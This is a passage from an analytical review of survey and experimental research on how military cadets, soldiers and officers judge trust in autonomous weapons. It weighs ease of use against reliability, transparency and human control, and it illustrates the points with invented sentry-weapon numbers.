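The same share of cadets, 88.5%, rated accountability and loss of control as at least "somewhat important", but more of them felt strongly about control. These totals include the 29.1% who called accountability "somewhat important" and the 13% who said the same of loss of control. Galliott and Wyatt infer from the gap in the stronger answers that more cadets worried about a robot going rogue than about who would answer for its actions, which holds only if the "somewhat important" answers are left out.

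The weaker concern about accountability is still interesting because a junior officer may be blamed for an autonomous weapon's error. Galliott and Wyatt described an error by a robot of the third kind, working in its set area according to the manufacturer's instructions, and asked the cadets to rank who should be held responsible. The ranking ran from "most responsible" to "somewhat responsible", so the cadets could not say that someone bore no responsibility.

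*An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (2021) draws on a separate survey of 48 scholars and policymakers, mostly in the Asia Pacific, which included a similar question. Of these respondents, 56.7% placed the manufacturer among the three parties most responsible for a mistaken attack on a civilian vehicle, and 47% included the commander who had ordered the weapon into use. Most of the ten Australian respondents ranked both that commander and the supervising officer in the middle of the list. The respondents were not cadets, but their answers suggest that even specialists disagree about how much a supervising officer should answer for.

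The cadets rated benefits in a similar pattern to risks. Between 83% and 89% considered it important that robots might reduce harm to Australian forces, to allies and to civilians. Fewer than 12% said the same about harm to enemy combatants, and Galliott and Wyatt consider this a reason for more ethics training. Only 26.5% thought lower costs were important, although Galliott and Wyatt had expected cadets to value savings as military planners do.

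Accuracy and safety therefore mattered more to the cadets than money or organisational upheaval. The list of risks did not include difficulty of use, so the ratings do not show whether the cadets would have placed it closer to accuracy (86%) or to unit cohesion (45.4%).

### The ten design factors

Galliott and Wyatt dealt with ease of use in a separate paper on how design affects officers' trust. It covers two lists of five factors. The first list is about the system as a whole:

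- how well the officer can understand how it works
- how easy it is to use
- how the officer feels about it during use
- how well it serves the officer's purpose
- how well it suits the operational context.

The second list contains information that a robot might make available to its supervisor. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of each item for the sentry weapon.

| Information for the supervisor | What the sentry's tablet might show |
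|---|---|
| Who authorised the robot's actions | The name of the person who armed it, and the time |
| What the robot plans to do | Which figure it will fire on next, and when |
| How much risk it will take in targeting decisions | How sure it must be before it fires |
| Whether it has understood a command | The new boundary of its area, drawn on a map |
| How confident it is in the decisions behind its actions | A 62% probability that the figure is an attacker |

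Galliott and Wyatt conclude from the responses that ease of use and users' perception of the concept of using an autonomous weapon would be less of a barrier to "trusted deployment" than the need for robust, transparent and reliable decision-making processes in the weapon and for meaningful monitoring by its operators or supervisors. Their abstract gives this order but no percentages for the ten factors, so it does not show how far behind ease of use came.

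Galliott and Wyatt report that the cadets put information about the weapon's decisions ahead of a screen that takes little effort to use. The interface still matters, because it would have to provide every item on the second list. For example, a weapon may calculate its own confidence, but a lieutenant won't know the result until the screen shows a number or a warning.

The two are hard to separate in practice, because a lieutenant who can only glance at a tablet showing all five items might miss the one that matters. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says*, a study led by Lisa Matsuyama also found that transparency mattered more to acceptance than usefulness or ease of use. But Matsuyama noted that people's views of a system's usefulness and ease of use can change dramatically with the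 information they receive. If so, an officer who rates transparency highly may partly want a system that is easier to use.

More information also does not always lead to better decisions. A later publication from the Australian Army Research Centre pointed out that there was still no evidence that labels such as "vehicle" or "person" on an image reduce errors, though designers may assume they do. Australian researchers have since tested such labels in an experiment.

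Both lists omit two important properties. The first is a way to stop the weapon. A supervisor could have all five kinds of information and still be unable to prevent a shot, for example if the display runs six seconds late. The closest item is confirmation that the robot has understood a command, but this helps only if "cease fire" is among the commands and takes effect in time. The second is reliability. None of the ten factors is how often the weapon is right, although "how well it serves your purpose" could include it. The part of the conclusion about reliable decisions must therefore rely partly on interpretation or on other answers, such as the high ratings for accuracy and safety.

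The word "barrier" can also be read in two ways. Ease of use may have little influence on the cadets' trust, or it may have a good deal of influence but the cadets expected no trouble with it. People in their early twenties who have used smartphones since childhood may assume that they can learn any tablet. On the second reading, ease of use would become a barrier as soon as the army gave them a tablet that didn't respond to gloved fingers. Some serving soldiers have in fact put simplicity first.

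The paper's other conclusion, that the concept of an autonomous weapon is a lesser barrier, also does not obviously fit with the cadets' reluctance about the fourth robot. Perhaps they doubted that a robot that sets its own tasks could be reliable or open to monitoring, rather than objecting to autonomy itself. In that case, better design might win many of them over. But a clearer display would not change the minds of cadets who rejected the robot because they believe no machine should decide to kill. Follow-up interviews could show which cadets held which view, and Galliott and Wyatt recommended interviews or focus groups.

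### Stated importance and measured effect

A factor's stated importance, which is how much cadets say it matters to them, can differ considerably from its measured effect, which is how much their trust or choices change when the factor changes. This can happen even if every cadet answers honestly.

Suppose a lieutenant must choose between two sentry weapons and considers reliability three times as important as ease of use. (All the numbers are invented.) Each weapon has a score from 0 to 10 for both properties, with an accuracy of 95% counting as 9.5. The lieutenant's trust is a weighted average:

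trust = (0.75 × reliability) + (0.25 × ease of use)

| | Reliability | Ease of use | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 9.4 | 8 | 9.05 |
| Weapon B | 9.5 | 3 | 7.88 |

Weapon B is slightly more accurate, but the lieutenant trusts weapon A more. The difference in reliability adds only 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 to B's score, while the difference in ease of use adds 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 to A's. Reliability has more weight, but the weapons are nearly equal in it, so ease of use determines which one the lieutenant trusts more.

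The same lieutenant would keep trusting weapon A more until its accuracy fell below about 78%. At 80%, A makes 20 mistakes in every hundred decisions and B makes five, but A still scores 8.0 and B 7.88. A lieutenant who truthfully says that reliability matters three times as much could therefore still trust the less accurate weapon more because of its screen.

How much a factor affects a lieutenant's choice between two weapons depends on how much the weapons differ in it, which a rating of importance does not measure. If both weapons were equally easy to use, ease of use would have no effect on the choice, however important the lieutenant said it was. Armies will presumably reject weapons that test badly before any platoon receives them, so the weapons that lieutenants do receive may be similar in accuracy but quite different in their controls. Ease of use would then matter more in the field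 than the questionnaire ratings suggest.

There are further reasons for caution about the cadets' ratings. The cadets were not shown an interface, so each had to imagine what "easy to use" meant. Almost all were under 25 and still in training, so few are likely to have supervised an autonomous weapon. They could also rate every factor as important, and on the list of benefits most of them rated nine out of ten as at least somewhat important. Finally, a military academy teaches its students that accuracy and safety matter, so a cadet who admitted to trusting a lethal weapon because it was easy to use would sound irresponsible, even on an anonymous form.

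The ratings still show what future officers are likely to ask about when offered a weapon. A supplier who cannot answer questions about accuracy will probably lose their confidence early. The ratings may also describe fairly well how officers decide when they have time to think and can read the test results, but they are a poorer guide to what the same officers will do at night with a tablet they find easy or confusing to use.

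Researchers have to vary a factor to measure its effect. They can describe different weapons to different people and compare how much trust each description produces. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* has charts of this kind, which show US service members' average trust for each feature of a hypothetical military technology. Testing the cadets' claim about ease of use would require real tablets, because descriptions alone could not test it.

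### Training

Based on the survey, Galliott and Wyatt recommend training that acclimatises officers to autonomous systems at every stage of their education, either in the academy's curriculum or in each service's own training. They say lessons in small-unit tactics should include robots, and companies and smaller units should experiment with them in exercises and war games, using tabletop versions where no suitable machines are available. They hope this will build trust, correct mistaken ideas about robots and encourage junior officers to find new uses for them.

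The survey did not test any training, though, and the recommendation treats the cadets' reluctance partly as something to overcome. Some of that reluctance may be justified, because a cadet could fully understand a robot that sets its own tasks in any environment and still not want to fight beside it.

Training that only makes officers more comfortable with the sentry weapon would lead them to overrule it less often at night as well as by day. An exercise could avoid this by including the weapon's failures. If the sentry misjudged some approaches after dark and the instructors reviewed each case with the cadets the next morning, the cadets could learn when to overrule it. The instructors could also record whether the cadets did so the following night, and whether they did so sooner with one tablet than with another.

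## Questionnaires and interviews with other officers and soldiers

The Australian cadets ranked ease of use below reliable decisions, transparency and monitoring, but probably few of them had tried to operate an armed robot in the field. Some American soldiers have come close to doing so. When army researchers asked soldiers what advice they would give engineers on autonomous weapons, "simple to use" was one of the most common answers. Studies of other officers and of drone operators help show whether the soldiers disagreed with the cadets or were answering a different question.

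### Soldiers' advice to engineers

Between December 2023 and September 2024, researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey questioned soldiers, most of them American, after exercises and online. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe four questionnaires:

- 15 open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons, which 88 soldiers answered in their own words
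- ten statements about robots on the battlefield, armed or not, which 140 soldiers rated
- 18 questions about how confident an AI would have to be before a soldier acted on its judgement, with 22 respondents
- a trial version of the same idea under stricter and looser rules for opening fire, with ten respondents.

These add up to 260 completed questionnaires from what the researchers call "over 130" soldiers, so many people presumably filled in more than one.

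The result about simplicity appears to come from the open questions. In *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, Mezzacappa (2025) reported that the most frequent answers were that the weapon should be simple to use, should not slow the unit down, and should be reliable. Next came controllability, which included stop switches, self-destruct mechanisms and a display of the system's status. The soldiers also wanted control over the weapon's lethality, as long as this was not a burden. One wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me." Mezzacappa gave no counts, so it is unclear whether simplicity was mentioned more often than reliability.

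The soldiers wanted one device for flying, aiming and firing, and they preferred joysticks and game-style controllers. They doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle. They also asked for weatherproof equipment that would not overload the operator's senses.

Soldiers wanted autonomous weapons to be transparent as well as simple. Mezzacappa and colleagues found that they judge the whole weapon, as they would any other, by its ease of use, reliability, weight, power supply and ruggedness. They also expected an autonomous weapon to distinguish targets from non-targets, explain how it reached its conclusions, and let people control it up to the moment of firing. They expected such weapons to reduce their workload, yet some answers implied that soldiers would have to stay near the weapon and watch it more closely than usual, so a lieutenant who counted on the sentry weapon to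 free two soldiers for other work might still need one of them to watch it.

Their answers about confidence are harder to interpret. On average, soldiers wanted an AI to report 70% to 80% confidence before they would act, but in the open answers they asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some would accept no friendly fire at all. These demands can conflict. If the reported confidence is accurate, 25 of every 100 people the AI labels as attackers with 75% confidence are not attackers. The questions covered several stages, from finding a target to attacking it, so some soldiers may have needed less certainty to take a closer look than to shoot. Others may not have realized that 75% confidence means one mistake in four. A tablet that showed only the percentage would be transparent in a sense, but soldiers could still misjudge the risk.

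Most of the soldiers imagined that a company (perhaps 150 people under a captain) or a larger unit would hold the weapons and lend them to platoons. According to Mezzacappa, this would allow more experienced oversight. A lieutenant could also receive the sentry in the afternoon and have to rely on it that night. Ease of use would then matter more than if the platoon had trained with its own weapon for months.

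Many of the respondents had probably just handled armed robots. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events at which the same laboratory studied 114 soldiers, mainly infantry. At one, soldiers fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks, and 11 members of a platoon trained with an armed drone and used it. At another, soldiers dropped training rounds from three drones until all of them had broken. A four-legged robot with a gun also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it adjusted its sights and completed a round of practice. After a day like that, soldiers could be expected to ask for something simple and reliable.

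The laboratory also tried to measure trust at these events, partly by asking soldiers to choose between the AI and a human comrade. A statistical analysis sorted the questions into four groups, but one group made little sense, and the researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly. Their clearest published findings therefore concern what soldiers want from a weapon rather than how much they trust it. The soldiers also seem to have mostly operated the machines themselves rather than supervised weapons that pick their own targets. Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that their questions did not separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons well enough, and they want to question soldiers in future after hands-on use of a specific system.

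### Two accounts of the same interviews

The Naval Postgraduate School in California teaches mostly serving officers. *Autonomous systems adoption challenges and requirements management solutions* (Van Bossuyt, Mesmer and Weger, 2019) describes a plan to question the school's students, other service members, defence engineers and contractors about what might stop the armed forces from adopting autonomous systems. The team later interviewed 47 active-duty students, asking mostly open questions, then transcribed the answers and sorted them into categories.

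The team has published two different conclusions. Based on these interviews, the University of Alabama in Huntsville announced that transparency mattered more than usefulness or ease of use. *Insight into User Acceptance and Adoption of Autonomous Systems* (Weger, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2023), a later journal article, instead identifies ease of use and reliability as the significant factors, whatever the level of automation.

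The announcement ranked only three factors and left out reliability, which may explain part of the difference. How researchers sorted the officers' remarks may explain more. If an officer says, "I want to see at a glance what it's about to do," one researcher could classify the remark as being about transparency and another as being about ease of use. Anyone who cites these interviews as proof that officers put one above the other is relying on the researchers' classification.

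The team also took a list of likely influences on trust from earlier research: the system's effectiveness, its transparency, the risk its task carries and the mental workload it imposes. Workload overlaps with ease of use because an awkward interface takes up attention, but a lieutenant in a firefight could be overloaded even with a perfect interface.

Matsuyama illustrated ease of use with a game controller. She suggested that operators would probably accept a weapon's controller more readily if it resembled an Xbox controller than if its buttons were unfamiliar. The team had not tested this, though it fits the Armaments Center soldiers' preference for game-style controls. Her example also shows that "easy" can simply mean familiar, since an Xbox controller has two sticks and more than a dozen buttons and may baffle someone who has never held one. A familiar controller could help a young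 lieutenant stop the sentry sooner, but it might also make an unproven weapon feel better understood than it is.

The team found no significant differences between the branches of the armed forces, and Matsuyama took this to mean that the branches agreed. Forty-seven interviewees are too few to show that. If they had come equally from four branches, each branch would have had about 12. Even if eight of 12 sailors and only four of 12 soldiers had called ease of use essential, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

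### Testing, radio links and human control

Officers with longer service have described what would make them trust AI but have said little about controls. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's general staff officer course in 2023 and 2025. They presented the results at a European conference on cyber warfare in 2026. The 134 respondents, 69% of those invited, had served for about ten to fifteen years. They rated six statements and could add comments.

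One of the six statements put to the officers was that they could rely directly on an AI system's picture of a military operation. Many replied that they could do so only if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice, and had understandable logic. None of the statements mentioned ease of use, but in comments on another statement, some officers wanted to limit AI case by case according to its reliability, security and usability.

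Turunen and Keinonen conclude that officers want a human "on the loop", but in many comments, officers went further and insisted that people should always have the last word, which describes a human "in the loop". An officer who insists on this has not agreed to supervise a weapon like the sentry. The survey also found that opinions can change quickly. By autumn 2025, most answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, partly because officers thought limits would help an adversary.

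Drone operators in Lithuania were more concerned with what could go wrong during a flight. Navickienė (2026), in *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, interviewed six people who had flown drones, some of them recommended by others. They spoke of weather, range, and the stability of the radio link and video picture. Some lost trust when a drone did not perform as its manufacturer had promised. The operators gained trust from long practice with the same system, from commanders who tolerated mistakes, and from knowing that a drone would return safely if it lost contact.

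That last point also applies to autonomous weapons. A drone that loses its link can fly home, but a sentry weapon that loses contact with the lieutenant's tablet must either stop firing or continue without supervision. The lieutenant needs to know in advance which it will do.

Navickienė includes system complexity among the technical influences on trust. She also writes that operators under pressure tend to choose simpler systems, but she credits this to Hoff and Bashir's earlier review, so it should not count as new evidence from the six operators. Some operators said that older colleagues might trust a system less because of a language barrier, which hints at a usability problem. If the menus or manuals are in a foreign language, soldiers may struggle with a screen that its designers consider simple.

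Trust can also depend on who controls a weapon, even when the result is the same. For *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017), Verdiesen emailed a questionnaire to about 40 military colleagues in June 2017, and they passed it on within the Dutch defence ministry. It drew 239 usable responses, 149 of them from military personnel. Everyone read about a drone protecting a convoy near Mosul in Iraq. The drone attacked an approaching car, killing its four passengers and five children who were playing nearby. Each person received one of three versions at random: a human operated the drone, the drone was autonomous, or the drone was autonomous and weighed the pros and cons before it attacked.

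Respondents trusted the human-operated drone more to act correctly in future, although the attack and the deaths were identical. They trusted the two autonomous drones about equally, so describing one as deliberating seems not to have increased trust. The lower trust in autonomous drones was not necessarily prejudice, since respondents may have expected a human operator to learn from the children's deaths and a machine to repeat the mistake.

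Only 64 people completed the human-operated version of the Dutch questionnaire, compared with 96 for the plain autonomous one, which weakens the comparison. Verdiesen suspected that either the software was faulty or some people dropped out because they had expected to read about autonomous weapons. If people dropped out for that reason, the groups may have differed from the start. The questionnaire did not cover ease of use, so it cannot show whether a better interface would reduce the distrust.

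### What small samples can show

Interviews are good for discovering concerns that researchers had not thought of. If, for example, three in ten Lithuanian drone operators worry about lost radio links and a researcher picks six operators at random, the chance that at least one has this worry is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If only one in ten operators has the worry, the chance is 47% with six interviews but more than 99% with 47 interviews. Interviewees can also give reasons for their answers, which they cannot do with a rating from 1 to 5.

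Small samples are much worse for ranking concerns. If half of 47 randomly chosen officers named ease of use, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. With 88 soldiers, it would still be about 10. A factor that came second in such a sample could easily rank first among all officers.

None of these studies used a random sample, either. Verdiesen's colleagues passed the questionnaire to people they knew, and soldiers at a robotics exercise may be keener on robots than soldiers who did not attend. Standard margins of error do not account for this bias, and a larger sample would not remove it. The Finnish survey is better in this respect because everyone in the group was invited and most replied, but its results describe officers preparing for senior staff work, not lieutenants.

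### Why soldiers and cadets differ over simplicity

The American soldiers and the Australian cadets both wanted reliability, and the soldiers' requests for stop switches and a status display resemble the monitoring that the cadets wanted. They disagreed about simplicity, though the way the researchers asked may account for some of the difference.

The cadets responded to a list of factors, while the soldiers wrote down whatever came to mind. Counting the soldiers' answers shows how many of them thought of a factor, not how much it matters to them. To use invented numbers, if 40 of the 88 soldiers had written "simple to use" and 20 had asked for a stop switch, all 88 might still refuse a weapon without a stop switch, because the other 68 might have thought it too obvious to mention.

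But people answering open questions do not always name simplicity most often. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) asked 12 employees of the American firm Sonalysts, all with military backgrounds, what would lead them to trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. The most common answer, given by three people, was understanding how it makes decisions. Two mentioned a history of good performance, and two wanted it to signal when it could not handle a problem. Nobody named ease of use. If a quarter of such people would normally name it, the chance that 12 random respondents would all leave it out is about 3%.

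The purpose of the question may matter more than its format. McCarthy and colleagues, like the Australian researchers, asked about trust, whereas the Armaments Center asked for advice to engineers. A soldier could distrust the sentry mainly because it misidentifies people, yet tell its designers to simplify the controls because they can fix that. In that case, the soldiers and cadets might not disagree. This explanation fits the answers best, but the groups also differed in other ways.

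| Group | Relevant experience | How researchers asked | Place of ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian cadets | Probably little | Ratings of listed factors, about trust | Below reliability, transparency and monitoring |
| US soldiers (Mezzacappa and colleagues) | Many had probably just used prototypes | Open questions, for advice to engineers | Among the most frequent answers |
| US military students (Weger and Matsuyama) | Active-duty service | Interviews about acceptance | Beside reliability in one account, below transparency in the other |
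| Sonalysts staff (McCarthy and colleagues) | Military service, little with autonomous systems | Open question about trust | Not named |
| Finnish officers (Turunen and Keinonen) | Ten to fifteen years' service | Ratings of statements, with comments | Not asked |
| Lithuanian operators (Navickienė) | Practical drone flying | Interviews about trust | Complexity is one of several influences |

Long service alone does not seem to make people put simplicity first, since the Finnish officers and the Sonalysts staff had served for a long time and wrote about testing and the machine's logic instead. Recent experience with an awkward prototype is a more plausible reason for doing so. The Lithuanian operators also had practical experience, yet they spoke mainly of radio links and weather. They may have grown so used to their controls that they no longer noticed them.

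Rank and task could have the same effect as experience. An enlisted soldier who sets up and operates a weapon has to deal with a bad menu every time, while a commander may only see that the weapon was late. The Armaments Center's events included infantry officers and enlisted soldiers, but the researchers collected too little personal information to compare ranks properly. They did notice that decision-makers in particular asked for direct experience with the weapon in many difficult conditions. A lieutenant commands the sentry's operator and may have to take over the tablet if the operator is hurt, and so has something in common with both groups.

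The effects of experience and rank can't be separated in the published answers, because most of the people who had handled the weapons were also the people who would operate them. Differences in the answers could also reflect the passage of time, since the cadets answered in 2019, before the war in Ukraine made small armed drones familiar to armies. The laboratory gave some soldiers trust questionnaires before and after training. Adding the Australian list of factors to both questionnaires could show whether the same person rates ease of use higher after a few nights with the machine.

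The two groups may also have understood "easy" differently. The cadets rated an imagined device. The soldiers mentioned simplicity alongside not slowing the unit down, and they also cared about weight and power. A soldier who has to carry the sentry's batteries up a hill and set it up in the dark might call it hard to use even if its screen is simple. Part of what the soldiers called simplicity may therefore be closer to what the cadets' questionnaire called suiting the operational context.

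## Survey experiments that vary a weapon's attributes

Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has tested how changing the description of a military system affects trust in it, rather than asking people what matters to them. His respondents were senior American officers and cadets. The experiments measured the effects of autonomy, precision and legal oversight, but none of the descriptions mentioned an interface.

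### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent judges several hypothetical systems. The systems are described by the same attributes, such as accuracy and purpose, and a computer chooses the level of each attribute at random. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), market researchers use the method to estimate what buyers will pay for, and political scientists use it to study how voters judge candidates.

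Random drawing matters because good features often come together in real weapons. An expensive sentry weapon may have both a better camera and a better tablet, so researchers could not tell which of the two made an officer trust it. If the computer draws the levels independently, easy-to-use tablets are paired with good cameras about as often as hard-to-use tablets are. Apart from chance, any difference in trust between descriptions with easy tablets and those with hard ones is then due to the tablet.

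Researchers call the result the average marginal component effect. It is the change in average trust when one attribute switches from a baseline level to another, averaged over all the combinations of the other attributes:

average effect = sum over all combinations of [share of descriptions with that combination × (mean trust at the new level − mean trust at the baseline level)]

In this invented example, officers rate their trust in versions of the sentry from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). The versions differ only in their accuracy and their tablet.

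| | Hard tablet | Easy tablet | Effect of the easy tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 95% accurate | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 |

If half of the descriptions have each level of accuracy, the average effect of the easy tablet is (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.12. The average effect of higher accuracy, calculated the same way, is (0.5 × 0.40) + (0.5 × 0.24) = 0.32. Accuracy therefore affects these officers' trust more than the tablet does. But the tablet's average doesn't show that the easy tablet raises trust more in the less accurate weapon, which warrants less trust, than in the more accurate one.

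The average also depends on how often the researchers describe each weapon. If 80% of the descriptions were of the accurate sentry, the average effect of the easy tablet would fall to (0.2 × 0.20) + (0.8 × 0.04) = 0.072, even though the officers' opinions had not changed.

### The War College experiment

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from officers like these. Nearly 100 gave usable answers. Each read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally powerful enemy, and each time rated their trust in it from 1 to 5, for a total of more than 800 ratings.

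The Modern War Institute published the results in words and a chart, as evidence about trust on the battlefield. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports effect sizes and presents them as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. The two accounts have the same date, colleges and design, and they quote some of the same comments from officers, so they almost certainly describe the same experiment. The effect sizes below therefore apply to both.

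Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step of the original scale is 0.25.

| Attribute | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
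| Purpose | Gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| American soldiers saved | Various numbers | Trust was low (0.58) when only 0–2 were saved |
| Platform | Ground or space instead of air | No clear effect |
| Other countries using the technology | China, Russia, France and others | No clear effect |

Because the officers gave ratings, these effects are more precisely changes in the average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. Full autonomy lowered the average rating by about a third of a step, and maximum precision raised it by a little under half a step.

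Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, partly because the descriptions varied them so widely, from 0–2 to 1,000–2,000, while precision varied only from moderate to maximum. If the highest number of deaths had been 20, the effect would presumably have been much smaller. The table therefore does not show that civilian lives matter about three times as much to officers as precision does.

The random drawing also produced strange systems. An officer might read about a communications relay that killed civilians, or a maximally precise system that killed a thousand. Lushenko argues that such combinations resemble the uncertainty of military planning. They may also have led officers to invent explanations, which could differ between officers.

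Average trust was almost the same under international rules (0.67) as under American rules (0.66), although Lushenko emphasises international regulation. Having some rules seems to have mattered more than who set them. Regulation also raised trust nearly as much as maximum precision did, even though each description stated the system's precision separately. Officers may have taken regulation as a sign that someone had tested the system, or as protection from blame if it failed.

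The officers trusted shared control most (0.68) and full autonomy least (0.59), with manually operated AI in between. The Australian cadets, in contrast, were most willing to deploy with the robot whose every function a human controlled. But the cadets were answering a different question, whether to go into combat beside a robot. Perhaps the senior officers also saw little point in an AI that a person has to operate throughout.

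Even for full autonomy, the average trust rating of 0.59 (about 3.4 out of 5) is above the middle of the scale, so the officers leaned slightly towards trust, although Lushenko describes them as sceptical. However, many of these ratings were for autonomous systems that gathered intelligence or relayed messages. Only fully autonomous systems used for strikes come close to being autonomous weapon systems, and that combination lowered trust by 0.12 when Lushenko analysed it separately. One officer wanted to see more than 95% accuracy before trusting such a system with no human to hold accountable.

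Some checks suggest the officers answered carefully. Lushenko showed them one description before and after the other nine, and their answers agreed 87% of the time. Each officer's ratings tend to resemble one another, so 800 ratings from 100 people contain less information than single ratings from 800 people would. Lushenko allowed for this in the analysis. Effects of about 0.05 were at the limit of what the experiment could detect. A better screen could easily have an effect of that size, so 100 officers might have been too few to show it even if the descriptions had included one.

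### From the war room to the platoon

The officers read about an army using a technology in a war. The scenario didn't include advising political leaders or deciding whether to fight, so the results are better evidence about battlefield use than about strategic decisions. Lushenko acknowledges that others may want to repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios, but argues that the attitudes are probably "scalable", meaning they apply from tactics up to strategy.

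The War College officers' answers may not tell us how much lieutenants would trust these systems. In a separate experiment, Lushenko found that officers' trust varied with the level at which an AI makes decisions. The War College officers were also judging systems as future generals, who would decide whether the army should have them, whereas a lieutenant has to decide how far to rely on a system while it is running, including whether to sleep.

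In November 2023, Lushenko extended the experiment to people closer to that position, nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They gave more than 4,000 ratings. According to the Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly if those systems contributed a great deal to the mission. The published account gives no effect sizes for the cadets, so the size of the gap is unknown.

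Lushenko attributes the cadets' trust to a willingness to accept some errors in exchange for success, rather than to misplaced optimism. But cadets who have never seen the result of a misidentified target may also underestimate the harm these errors do. Ramos's platoon learned how serious such an error is by wounding two of its own Rangers, an experience that a description can't fully convey.

The American cadets' answers also make the Australian survey less reassuring. Over 86% of the Australian cadets called inaccurate targeting an important risk, but they might still accept a less accurate weapon if they expected it to win the battle. The comparison is limited because the two groups came from different countries and nobody has given both surveys to the same cadets.

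It is unclear why the cadets were more trusting. They were younger than the officers, had less experience of war, and had grown up with digital technology. If youth or inexperience explains the difference, today's cadets will become warier as they serve, but if growing up with computers explains it, they and the lieutenants who follow them may remain just as trusting. Surveying the same people again after several years of service would help to separate these explanations.

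### Support without trust

Officers may also support weapons they do not trust. *AI and the future of warfare* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another experiment, run at the two war colleges that October. Four groups of officers each read about an AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either a human or a machine in charge. A fifth group read a baseline description without these details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

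Officers' trust and support were lowest when a machine was in charge of strategic decisions, at 18.8% and 18.3% below the baseline respectively. When a human oversaw strategic decisions, trust was only 10.5% below the baseline. But officers supported having a machine in charge of tactical decisions, which Lushenko calls "minotaur warfare", more than any other type of warfare, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

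Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox", but it has ordinary explanations. An officer might want the army to buy an unproven weapon so that it can be tested, or because a rival is buying one. Officers may also feel obliged to agree with their superiors. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast discussion with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko suggested that military culture teaches senior officers to support technologies they distrust, because their leaders call those technologies essential for staying ahead of an enemy.

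The figures are averages, so they do not show how many individual officers held both views. If ten officers averaged 3.5 for support and 3.0 for trust, five could have rated support one point higher than trust while the other five rated them equally, and none of the ten need distrust the weapon. "Minotaur warfare" also covers two rather different arrangements, a weapon that attacks without human oversight and a machine that directs human soldiers, and neither describes the position of a lieutenant supervising the sentry weapon.

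The finding still matters to that lieutenant because senior officers decide which weapons the army adopts but do not have to spend the night beside them. If they support a weapon they would not trust, the platoon has to rely on it anyway. An army's decision to buy a weapon is therefore poor evidence that its officers trust it.

Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow surveyed cadets about the same four types of warfare in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They questioned the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. In the podcast, Lushenko said one result was that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. If so, their attitudes depend on more than having grown up with computers. But the practical value of this training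 would depend on whether it also taught cadets when the machine was likely to be wrong.

In the same discussion, Sparrow warned against treating young people's familiarity with digital technology as a reason to defer to them. People who have grown up with a technology may understand it well, or they may have stopped noticing its faults.

### No attribute for the interface

None of the nine attributes in the War College experiment concerned ease of use. The officers did not learn what the controls looked like, how long the system took to master, or whether a tired person could operate it in the dark. The second experiment varied only who was in charge and at what level. The results therefore do not show whether usability affects trust, or how its effect compares with that of autonomy or precision.

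The experiments also leave out most of what the Australian cadets ranked above ease of use. The officers read nothing about whether the system explained its decisions or gave a supervisor time to stop it. In Lushenko's results, "oversight" means oversight by governments and laws. Shared control is closer to monitoring, but officers had to imagine how the sharing worked. Some may have pictured a clear display with a stop button, so part of their trust in shared control could have been trust in a good interface that the experiments never described.

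Conjoint experiments can include such features. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents chose between two AI hiring systems at a time instead of rating them. The attributes included the error rate, whether the system explained its decisions and whether a human would review a rejection. An attribute's average effect was the change in the chance that respondents would pick a system. *From Prompts to Preferences* mentions a conjoint study of the interfaces people prefer for generative AI.

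A similar experiment on the sentry weapon could vary its accuracy, the explanations it gives, the time available to stop a shot and the results of usability trials. The descriptions could state that soldiers in gloves took two seconds, or eight, to make the weapon safe, rather than calling a tablet "easy to use". This would show how much knowing that a weapon is usable affects officers' trust, but not how much using it does.

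The researchers should also report the effect of usability separately for the 70% and the 95% accurate sentry. Even if a well-tested tablet raised trust in both, some of the extra trust could be deserved, because a soldier who can stop the sentry in two seconds will prevent some of its mistakes. To tell how much, the researchers would need to compare the officers' ratings with trials that measure how many mistakes soldiers prevent.

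### Designing a drone on a limited budget

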